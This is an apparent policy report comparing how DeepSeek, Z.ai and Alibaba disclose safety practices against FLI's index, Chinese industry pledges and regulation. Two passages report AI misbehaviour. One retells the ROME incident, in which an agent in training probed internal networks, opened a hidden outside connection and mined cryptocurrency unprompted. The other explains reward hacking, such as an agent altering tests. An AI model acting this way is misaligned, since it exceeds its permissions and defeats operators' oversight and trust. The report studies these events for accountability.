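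All of this appeared in English well before FLI's cut-off, but it would not have filled the gaps for V4. It describes an older model, R1, and mostly covers whether R1 refuses harmful requests, not how much help it could give if it complied.

However, the paper came out between the two 2025 editions of the FLI Index, which may help explain why DeepSeek's Risk Assessment score rose between them. The grade went back to an F when FLI switched to assessing V4. If the safety report caused the rise, DeepSeek lost the credit because it published nothing similar for V4.

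DeepSeek also had a particular reason to write that report. According to *Nature*'s news coverage, the team added details about safety in response to comments from the journal's reviewers. DeepSeek could evidently produce such material for someone whose approval it wanted, but it did not reply when FLI asked.

Concordia AI wrote in October 2026 about how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in agents. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a coding agent alters the tests its program is supposed to pass. Work on this problem could count under FLI's indicator for technical safety research, since a model that learns to cheat is harder to control. But it is weak evidence that DeepSeek worries about severe risks, because it also has a commercial use: customers don't want agents that fake their results. Concordia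 AI's report came four months too late for FLI's July edition.

One incident suggests that DeepSeek sometimes acts without saying anything. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz sent emails to many addresses and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. Somebody closed the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied, according to evidence FLI collected. Outsiders know about the leak and the repair only because Wiz published them. DeepSeek may likewise run tests on V4 that it never mentions, though nothing in Chinese or English shows that it does.

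### Z.ai

Z.ai has disclosed the most of the three, partly because it needed investors. A month after its January listing, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described the listing documents of Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax as "a new channel of visibility" into how Chinese developers talk about safety. Concordia AI follows Chinese sources professionally, so if the prospectuses were a new source even for its staff, Chinese readers had little information before.

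A prospectus is better evidence of how a company is run than of how it tests models. It carries more weight than a blog post because directors can be liable for false statements in it, but it only has to cover what matters to investors. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, where prospectuses are published in both Chinese and English, so reviewers didn't need Chinese to read it. The prospectus would be most useful for FLI's indicator on company structure. The listing should also eventually produce evidence on whistleblowing, because under Hong Kong's corporate governance code listed companies are expected to have a whistleblowing policy or explain why they don't. Z.ai's annual reports are now a good place to look for the governance details that FLI's reviewers could not find.

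The survey answers say more about safety work than the public documents do. Z.ai told FLI that:

- it had commissioned no independent organisation to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release;
- it had no published safety framework;
- it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control, which it had not published because "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions";
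- its Safety Center had at least ten technical staff, who worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks;
- it had shown within the past year that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, had held an emergency drill, and had round-the-clock contacts with government agencies.

The first answer probably explains much of Z.ai's fall in Risk Assessment since December 2025, when reviewers praised its openness to outside evaluators. For the 2026 edition, FLI reworded its questions to find out whether evaluators had financial or other ties to the company. Z.ai may have stopped using outside testers, or the ones it used may not count as independent under the new wording. Because Z.ai gave this answer itself, a better search in Chinese probably wouldn't change it.

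Z.ai's emergency measures look impressive next to the rest, and FLI's reviewers gave the company credit for them. Z.ai may have adopted them partly because of official guidance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the standards body TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 on classifying and responding to AI security incidents. The guidelines don't explicitly cover frontier risks, though they mention models that share hacking techniques. If Z.ai was following them, Alibaba and DeepSeek may well have similar arrangements that they didn't report to FLI.

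Z.ai also appears to have reported using task-specific fine-tuning, a test that outsiders would not expect. The developer deliberately trains its model to be good at something dangerous before release, to see how bad the result could get. This suits open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can do the same. Z.ai seems to have used the test for "deceptive alignment / autonomy", meaning a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims or that acts on its own. Yet FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for GLM-5 under scheming and misalignment, probably because that indicator draws on model cards and Z.ai described the test only in the survey.

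This is probably the best example of missing evidence in FLI's material, but it is a modest one. Z.ai gave no results and seems to have left out biology and hacking, where retraining by outsiders is most worrying. OpenAI tested its own open-weight models this way in both areas and published the results in a paper. It is also unclear which model Z.ai was describing, because the survey as FLI printed it names GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's frontier model, while the grading sheets assess GLM-5.

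In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. The company said it was holding them back because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published the model's scores on CyberGym and on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on a browser engine. This was a change from six months earlier, when Z.ai treated a CyberGym score as just another benchmark result.

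Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the company ran CyberGym inside the Claude Code programming tool, at maximum reasoning effort, without web access and with no time limit on each task. FLI looks for this kind of detail under its elicitation indicator, because a test run at low effort could make a dangerous model look safe. If the card had existed in May, it would have answered at least part of that indicator and given reviewers evidence to assess on cyber risk. The two-week evaluation by security partners might also have counted as external testing, depending on how independent the partners were and whether they could publish.

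The delay is a weaker safeguard than the restrictions American companies place on comparable models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks, with no end date. Z.ai's restriction ended once the weights were public, so its lasting benefit may be mostly that defenders had some time to prepare. Even so, Z.ai tested for a dangerous capability, announced the result and changed its release because of it, which is a large part of what a safety framework is supposed to make a company do.

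### Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba's safety work is easy to underestimate because it is spread over several teams. FLI's reviewers credited the company with two layers of safety work, one in the team that builds the Qwen models and another in Alibaba's security department.

The Qwen team's best-known safety tool is Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models released in September 2025. The models label users' prompts and a chatbot's answers as safe, controversial or unsafe, and one version checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. The tool works in 119 languages and dialects, and the team described it in an English technical report. Other developers can build on it, but it would not have filled FLI's gaps, because the indicator covers whether anybody measured how good a weapon recipe Qwen could write, not whether a filter can block a request for one.

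Alibaba's most revealing disclosure concerns ROME, an agent with 30 billion parameters. During a routine training run, ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, all without being instructed to. The research team did not notice, but Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations that repeatedly coincided with particular training episodes. The researchers described the incident in a paper, which FLI dates to 2025, on their system for training agents.

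Months before FLI's cut-off, Alibaba published a paper in English about its model ROME misbehaving in training. FLI's reviewers gave Alibaba credit for this and called it more open about misalignment than its peers. FLI used the paper under safety incidents, but the entry on scheming and misalignment still reads "Not Mentioned" because it covers Alibaba's flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max. Outsiders don't know whether Alibaba checked that model for the same tendency.

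FLI's sheet on this incident also seems to contain a mistake in Alibaba's favour. Alibaba Cloud's entry includes a list of emergency measures attributed to the company survey, which Alibaba did not answer. The wording matches Z.ai's survey answers, yet Z.ai's own entry for the same indicator mentions only a privacy complaint. Reviewers who relied on the sheet may have credited Alibaba with Z.ai's drills and government contacts. Those who also read the survey would have seen these measures listed under Z.ai, and FLI does list incident response among Z.ai's strengths. The mistake can't have changed either company's overall score by much, but the two scores are almost equal.

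Such slips affect Western companies too. In the survey appendix, an answer about Google's Gemini models appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is safer to compare an entry with the company's own document before relying on it.

### Moonshot and ByteDance

FLI does not grade Moonshot AI or ByteDance, but their October 2026 disclosures show what Chinese companies under the same laws can make public.

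Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

The reduction is small, but Moonshot published a figure for its safeguard's effect, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has released anything comparable on cyber risk. The method also suits open-weight models better than refusals do, because restoring missing knowledge takes more work than training away a refusal. If FLI had been grading Moonshot, this disclosure would have counted as evidence on cyber risk.

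Two weeks before its item on Kimi, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. This is weaker evidence than a test result. It shows that ByteDance has assigned people to safety, but outsiders also need to know whether those people can stop a release. The department would probably still have earned ByteDance a little credit, as dedicated safety teams did for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

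### How much of the gap is language, and how much is silence

| Find | Before 3 June 2026? | Only in Chinese? | Would it have answered an FLI indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: safety report on R1 | Yes | No | Not for V4 |
| DeepSeek: work on reward hacking | Reported in October | No, reported in English | Possibly technical safety research |
| Z.ai: GLM-5's CyberGym score | Yes | No | FLI had it and did not count it |
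| Z.ai: prospectus | Yes | No, in both languages | Possibly company structure |
| Z.ai: survey answers | Yes | No | Yes, and FLI had them |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.3's scores and staged release | No, August | No | Yes, on cyber risk and elicitation |
| Alibaba: Qwen3Guard | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba: ROME incident | Yes | No | Yes, and FLI had it |
| Moonshot: less hacking material in training | No, October | No, reported in English | Yes, if FLI had graded Moonshot |
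| ByteDance: safety department | Reported in October | No, reported in English | A little, if FLI had graded ByteDance |

None of the ten finds was available only in Chinese, which makes sense because Chinese AI companies want foreign researchers to read their work. The host of Cognitive Revolution remarked in his interview with Concordia AI's Brian Tse that these companies publish their methods at international conferences, "generally in English". A developer that writes up its training methods in English could add a page on its safety tests.

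FLI's staff also read at least some Chinese. In its privacy entries, FLI cites Z.ai's Chinese-language terms and a WeChat notice in which a state cybersecurity centre said Z.ai's chatbot had collected more data than its users had authorised. In this case, the Chinese sources added evidence against the company.

A search that relies heavily on English reports will tend to miss what companies have disclosed only in Chinese. Talks, social media posts and internal standards could contain more, and a careful search in Chinese would probably find more remarks by employees and more details of product safety. These might slightly raise a company's score in Information Sharing. A full safety framework or a biological-weapons evaluation is much less likely to have gone unnoticed on a Chinese website, because Concordia AI would have strong reasons to publicise one, and Z.ai has confirmed that it has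 no published framework.

Language therefore explains little of the gap, and timing explains more, at least for Z.ai, whose first clear disclosure about a dangerous capability came ten weeks after the cut-off. Z.ai would need about 0.7 more grade points in Risk Assessment to move from a D- to a D overall, and its disclosures on GLM-5.3 could plausibly bring it close to that. A higher grade would mostly reflect new conduct, since Z.ai had commissioned no independent testing as of the spring. Part of Alibaba's problem is that its frankest disclosure concerns a model that FLI was not grading.

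The companies have not disclosed the rest in either Chinese or English, and DeepSeek has disclosed the least. DeepSeek would need about 1.4 more grade points across the six domains to get out of the F range, and none of the material from before June describes how it tested V4. Z.ai and Moonshot have begun to publish evidence about hacking, but none of the ten finds includes a result from any of the five companies on how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

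## Checking the December 2024 industry commitments against conduct

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the 17 Chinese companies that endorsed a set of voluntary commitments on 24 December 2024, promising in writing to test their models before release and to tell the public how they manage safety. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT, organised the pledge. Judging a company by its own promises is in one respect fairer than judging it by foreign criteria, because a company that chose the standard can't blame mismatched norms when it falls short. But this method covers only what the company promised, and the commitments leave out much of what Western assessors look for.

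### The six pledges and who signed them

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consists of six pledges. In plain words, each signatory promises to:

- put a designated leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, set "realistic" baselines for risk, and take appropriate precautions when it releases models openly;
- have experts attack its models in search of flaws (red-teaming) before each release or update;
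- protect its training data from tampering and its users' data from leaks;
- monitor the hardware and software that its AI runs on, probe them regularly for weaknesses, and have a plan for incidents;
- disclose how it manages safety, what its models can and can't do, and what risks they may carry;
- research the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Some familiar companies are hard to recognise in the English translation of the signatory list. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, while ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and China Mobile also signed. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. These five mostly make phones, network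 equipment or security products.

Moonshot AI is on neither list, but it has disclosed more about its safeguards against hacking than Alibaba or DeepSeek. Whether a company has signed therefore seems to be a poor guide to its conduct.

Nobody can enforce the pledges, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* called them the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken. Signing them may also carry more weight in China than a similar promise would elsewhere. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and that earlier AIIA recommendations and a joint industry pledge became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The December 2024 commitments may therefore become the basis for rules that companies have to follow.

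### How the pledges differ from the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among them, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed in November 2025.

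Singer concluded that the Chinese commitments were probably modelled on the Seoul commitments because the two texts are similar and share some identical language. They are similar on general good practice, such as red-teaming and disclosure, but much less so on limits on risk.

| Subject | December 2024 commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All AI models, with particular attention to large ones | Only the most capable general-purpose models |
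| Responsibility | A designated leader and a specialist team | Assigned roles with sufficient resources |
| Timing of tests | Before each release or update | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| What to test for | Safety and reliability in general reasoning and in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Severe and novel threats |
| Outside testers | No specific pledge | External red-teaming, and results from independent evaluators as appropriate |
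| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| When a model reaches the limit | General processes for reducing risk | A set procedure and, in the extreme, no development or release |
| Training and user data | Protection against tampering and leaks | No specific pledge |
| Open releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific pledge |
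| What to publish | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | Much the same, plus a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France |

The thresholds in the Seoul text and the baselines in the Chinese text commit a company to different things. Under the Seoul text, a company has to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and define it so that someone can check whether a model has crossed it. A signatory might, for example, decide not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the Chinese text, a company sets its own baseline and doesn't have to publish it, justify it or stop work because of it. The original Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which gives the company even more discretion. A rule that a chatbot must refuse 95% of banned requests would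 probably qualify as a baseline.

The testing pledge is similarly loose about frontier risk. A company could red-team every model for mistakes in medical and legal advice, never run a dangerous capability evaluation, and still meet the pledge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote "Not Mentioned" beside DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max for tests on weapons and hacking, but this does not mean that either developer broke the pledge. The same entry for Z.ai would be closer to a broken commitment, because Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which include red-teaming for severe threats.

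The Chinese text covers more than the Seoul text in other areas. It has whole pledges on data and infrastructure. It also mentions open releases, which the Seoul text does not, even though an open release takes a model out of its developer's control.

Singer suggests that China's leaders may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when they wanted to boost the economy with AI and reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. This plausibly explains why the companies didn't promise thresholds, but it doesn't show whether they need them. An assessor who cares about frontier risk can reasonably mark DeepSeek down for having no thresholds, but it would be wrong to say DeepSeek broke a promise, since it never promised any.

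### What the companies reported to CAICT

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details of how they were implementing the pledges by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile good practices for the whole industry. According to Concordia AI, it also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These are two of the best-known Western safety frameworks, so the ministry's own think tank was treating such documents as relevant to Chinese companies.

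AIIA published the results on 18 July 2025. According to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, 18 of the 22 signatories had disclosed what they were doing, and AIIA organized the disclosures into 43 typical practices under 20 labels, such as red-team testing and emergency response.

The disclosures contain only 43 practices, which suggests they are thin. Eighteen companies reporting one practice for each of six pledges would have produced 108. If several companies share a practice, readers learn even less about what any one of them does. Concordia AI described the disclosures on CAICT's website as brief, "relatively generic" summaries that gave no detailed insight into individual companies.

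What can be said about the three companies is therefore uneven:

- Alibaba definitely took part, since Bird & Bird names it together with Baidu. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry should govern AI safety, credits Alibaba with a governance body for AI safety. It adds that Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has set compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It gives no test result or risk limit. CAICT also thanks Alibaba for helping with the report, so this is hardly an independent finding.
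- DeepSeek took part according to a reader who commented on an article about the pledges. CAICT's report mentions DeepSeek's models only as software that others use, and describes no safety practice at the company.
- Z.ai signed too, but CAICT's report doesn't mention it at all.

DeepSeek and Z.ai probably reported something, since only four signatories did not, so at least 13 of the original 17 must have. But a report helps little in judging a company if nobody can connect it with that company's own tests or rules.

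One passage in CAICT's report suggests that the missing detail is absent from the companies' practice as well as from their reports. CAICT advises developers to set two kinds of limit, one for ordinary compliance and one for frontier risks. It cites Alibaba as an example of the first and OpenAI as an example of the second. OpenAI's framework grades dangerous capabilities and restricts the deployment of models above a certain level. By then, CAICT had received reports from 18 Chinese companies and had specifically pointed them to OpenAI's framework. If one of them had described a comparable policy, CAICT would have had good reason to cite it instead.

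CAICT has not published any check on whether the reports are true. In January 2026 it wrote that the industry could in future use sandbox trials and work with third parties to ensure that disclosures were accurate and effective. CAICT also tests models itself, and in July 2025, the month the disclosures came out, it released security evaluations of two DeepSeek models, nine Alibaba models and four Zhipu models. However, most of its reported results are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so outsiders can't compare a company's report with its models' results. This evidence is missing because CAICT publishes so little about individual companies in any language, not because Western assessors fail to read Chinese.

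### The July 2025 framework and the agent pledge

Eight days after the disclosures, CAICT led the release of an expanded text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It did so on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Chinese security site Secrss has the full text in Chinese and English.

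The first five pledges are essentially the same as in December. The sixth, on research, now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. A new seventh pledge covers international cooperation, including exchanges on how to identify and reduce risks, along with public education and skills training.

This is a smaller step towards frontier safety than it sounds. The text doesn't specify which risks it covers, although CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same event about AI helping to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The revision added misuse to the sixth pledge but removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which the signatories had undertaken in December to assess in agents and robots. That phrase was the pledge's only reference to loss of control, one of the two main dangers that Western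 safety frameworks address. The pledge still contains no thresholds and no promise to publish a framework.

AIIA led another set of commitments in early February 2026, on AI agent safety, and 13 Chinese companies signed. Concordia AI's one-line report of the pledge doesn't name the signatories, so the pledge can't count for or against any of the three companies here. The subject is relevant to Alibaba after the ROME incident. Soon after the pledge, Chinese authorities issued a series of security warnings in response to the rapid spread of an agent called OpenClaw. AIIA responded by collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests. If it publishes results by company, the agent pledge could become easier to check than the 2024 one.

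### The dispute over DeepSeek and the Seoul signatories

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments (the July 2025 framework) and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their promises. A reader called the article highly misleading. The reader said that the second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, so naturally companies had not signed it, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were implementing the first round.

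On this evidence, DeepSeek's absence from the framework's launch shows nothing about its attitude to safety. According to CAICT's release, members of CnAISDA launched the framework, and no company is named as a signatory. CnAISDA's founding members are research institutions and think tanks, so Alibaba and Z.ai were just as absent as DeepSeek. Concordia AI describes the new signatories as joining the original 17, which suggests that DeepSeek's December signature still stands. Elmgren, Singer and Guest may have known of a separate list, but their article doesn't include one.

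The framework's seven commitments are worded as a code of conduct, so the reader went too far in calling it a work plan. Only CAICT's accompanying remarks about further disclosure and testing describe future work. Two of the commitments were new or substantially changed, and a developer that wanted to endorse the new wording on frontier risk could presumably have done so publicly.

A report to CAICT on the December pledges can't fulfil the Seoul commitments, which require a published safety framework with thresholds, so the reader's reply doesn't rebut the claim about Seoul. DeepSeek never made the Seoul commitments, so its reporting is irrelevant to that claim.

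One document does seem to contradict the claim. The table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which FLI compiled in November 2025 as evidence for its reviewers, lists Z.ai's framework as published and its implementation as in progress. The entry is almost certainly wrong, because FLI's report the following month treated Z.ai as having no framework, and Z.ai told FLI in its 2026 survey answers that it had not published one. The entry for OpenAI uses nearly the same words, and FLI says it based some other entries in the table on company surveys, so Z.ai may have picked the closest option in a questionnaire. If reviewers believed the entry, it may have raised Z.ai's grade that winter.

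Elmgren, Singer and Guest were therefore right about Z.ai, whose failure to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 remains the clearest broken promise among the three companies. Z.ai said it kept its internal control plan private because too much remained uncertain, but the Seoul text gives little support for that reason. Under that text, companies may withhold sensitive details, but they are also expected to change their approaches as the science develops and explain the changes in public updates, so an imperfect framework would have met the commitment better than none.

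Mistral, like Z.ai, signed in Seoul and has no framework, and Elmgren, Singer and Guest called compliance around the world "patchy". Four of the Western companies that did publish frameworks have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development. Unlike Z.ai, though, those that published frameworks gave outsiders something to hold them to.

### Whether any Chinese company has published a framework since

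The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). There is no sign that a Chinese developer has joined them since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and Concordia AI ran no headline about a company framework between August and October 2026.

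Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the nearest Chinese equivalent, a risk management framework for developers, in July 2025. But no one can hold a company to such a framework until the company adopts this one or writes its own.

Of the three, Z.ai has come closest in practice, by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. But it did not say beforehand what score would trigger a delay, so nobody can predict whether it would do the same for its next model, or for one that was good at biology.

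### Checking the pledges one by one

The reports on CAICT's site contain little information about individual companies, so most of the evidence on the December pledges has to come from company papers, Z.ai's survey answers and incidents that outsiders discovered.

China's internet regulator supplied some further evidence in July 2026, in a notice on its campaign against AI abuses that the law firm Merits & Tree reproduced. According to the notice, DeepSeek had added anomaly checks to its data collection and preparation, which fits the pledge to detect tampering with training data. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints, and Zhipu had built a model to review content in several media. The Alibaba and Zhipu measures have more to do with banned or harmful content than with the December 2024 commitments. The regulator didn't say in the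 notice how well any of these safeguards work.

Wiz found DeepSeek's worst failure, an open database, in January 2025, soon after the company signed the commitments. The third pledge calls for encryption and access controls on the kind of user data that the database exposed. One leak doesn't prove that DeepSeek's security is still poor, but it is better evidence than an unattributed summary on a website.

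DeepSeek pledged to red-team models before releasing them, but it published its one detailed report on testing, which gives safety results for R1, eight months after releasing the model. That delay weakens the report as evidence that the company kept its pledge. Some of the tests may have preceded the release, but the report doesn't establish that.

Alibaba does best on the research pledge. In addition to Alibaba's safety filter and its paper on the ROME incident, its DAMO Academy published a paper in January 2025 on how a weaker supervisor can guide a stronger AI, a problem that could matter greatly for frontier risk. The researchers had two strong models debate each other and found that the debate helped a weak model learn to supervise better. Content regulators don't require this kind of work. One paper isn't enough to tell whether the research affects how Alibaba trains its Qwen models.

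In the table, "shown" means public evidence supports the main part of the pledge, "partly shown" means it supports some of the pledge, and "not shown" means there is too little evidence to tell. Only "broken" means there is evidence against the company. The last row covers the Seoul promise.

| Pledge | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team, risk baselines, care with open releases | Partly shown: reports at least ten technical safety staff and delayed GLM-5.3's weights, but has published no baseline | Partly shown: has safety teams and a governance body, but has published no baseline | Not shown: no public account of a safety team, and no known precautions for V4's open release |
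| Testing before release | Partly shown: published hacking tests for GLM-5.3, but gave no details of its final tests on GLM-5 | Not shown: no published safety tests for Qwen 3.5 Max | Not shown: published tests of R1 eight months after release, and none of V4 |
| Data security | Not shown: a state cybersecurity centre said its chatbot collected too much data, which the pledge doesn't clearly cover | Not shown: CAICT mentions compliance points for personal information, without details | Broken in January 2025 by the open database; the regulator has since credited it with screening its data |
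| Infrastructure security | Partly shown: reports an emergency drill and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies | Partly shown: its firewall caught ROME, though only after the agent had opened an outside connection | Broken in January 2025 in the same incident, despite the quick repair |
| Transparency | Partly shown: answered FLI's survey and described its GLM-5.3 tests, but disclosed little about GLM-5 | Partly shown: published the ROME incident, but little about the safety of its flagship model | Partly shown: described R1's safety and limits in detail, but not V4's |
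| Frontier research | Not shown: reports testing for deceptive behaviour, but has published no results | Shown: papers on supervising stronger AI and on the ROME incident | Partly shown: work on reward hacking in agents |
| Seoul: a published safety framework by February 2025 | Broken: none published | Did not sign | Did not sign |

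## Deciding how much credit Chinese regulation earns

A Chinese company risks little by ignoring an industry pledge, but it can lose a chatbot by launching it without the regulator's approval. This contrast underlies the common defence that Chinese developers publish few voluntary safety policies because the law already governs them. Whether the defence holds depends on the safety task. Where it does, some of what looks like weak practice reflects a difference in norms, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek deserve credit for obeying the rules.

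### The argument that law replaces voluntary policy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells its reviewers that American companies tend to make voluntary commitments while Chinese companies face draft laws and government standards, and that it is "not obvious" whether companies are more likely to follow the voluntary commitments or the draft laws and standards. Chinese companies often adopt recommended standards and prepare for rules that are still in draft, partly to keep officials' goodwill. They may therefore see little to gain from writing their own policies, especially if later official rules could contradict them.

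The penalties strengthen the argument. According to FLI's briefing, Chinese regulators can fine a provider up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend its service, remove its app from stores or revoke its licence, and some offences can lead to prison. The Western companies that weakened their pledges to pause development faced no comparable penalties for doing so.

However, the contrast between Chinese law and Western self-regulation is no longer accurate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have passed similar provisions. American companies therefore publish some of their safety evidence because the law requires it, and the defence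 of the Chinese companies works only for tasks that Chinese law covers.

### What a provider must do before and after launch

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), which White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* calls China's first specific administrative regulation on generative AI. It applies to services offered to the public in China. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

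Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, a provider must assess the service's security, file details of its algorithms and register the service with the CAC. The China Media Project describes this registration as a condition for launching any model legally in China.

After launch, the provider must label AI-generated content and protect personal data. If the provider finds illegal output, it must stop generating it, correct the model and notify the authorities. Separate rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

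Regulators do enforce some of these rules. Enforcement intensified in 2026, and *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) names the labelling requirements as a main cause. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised apps including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. An assessor can therefore assume that a large Chinese company takes labelling seriously, even if it has published no policy on it.

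Registration also gives the state a way to hold back a dangerous model. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls this a release gate, and the CAC could indeed refuse to register a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills. But the Interim Measures were written for public services, and they largely leave out models that a company uses only internally. They also don't clearly cover a developer that uploads its weights for people abroad to download, which is how DeepSeek and Z.ai release their best models. Officials could still stop an upload informally, but outsiders can't count that as a safeguard.

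### The test in GB/T 45654-2025

To pass the security assessment, providers use the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so nobody can be fined merely for breaching it. But regulators refer to it when judging whether a provider has met its binding duties, and FLI calls it a "de facto compliance benchmark".

The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024. It lists 31 risks, which TC260-003 sorts into five groups:

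| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, religion, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine |

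The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content that the service supports, and has to update it at least once a month. TC260-003 required at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also set these pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
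| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last check stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Some of its questions cover China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

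A model can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 sampled answers are unacceptable. That may be tolerable for insults or factual mistakes, but it would be far too lax for weapons, where a single useful answer could be enough. The test also examines what the model says in normal use, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation measures what it could do with its refusals removed. Because providers write their own question banks, two companies that pass may have faced tests of quite different difficulty.

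Still, the standard requires developers to train their models to refuse banned requests before launch. Models trained this way will probably do well on other tests of refusal, which may help explain why Alibaba's and Z.ai's models score so highly on Stanford's benchmarks. The standard does much less to address frontier risk. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards kept the drafts' focus on current harms.

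### Safety as control of political content

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, objects that much of this is not about safety. It points out that violations of core socialist values come first in the standard's list of risks. Providers may have to interpret these violations broadly. Sample questions partly written by a key body in the drafting process treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism.

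The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and instead described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added praise for official policy. One question per model proves little about how often models answer this way, but the answers show how the rules probably affect harmless requests.

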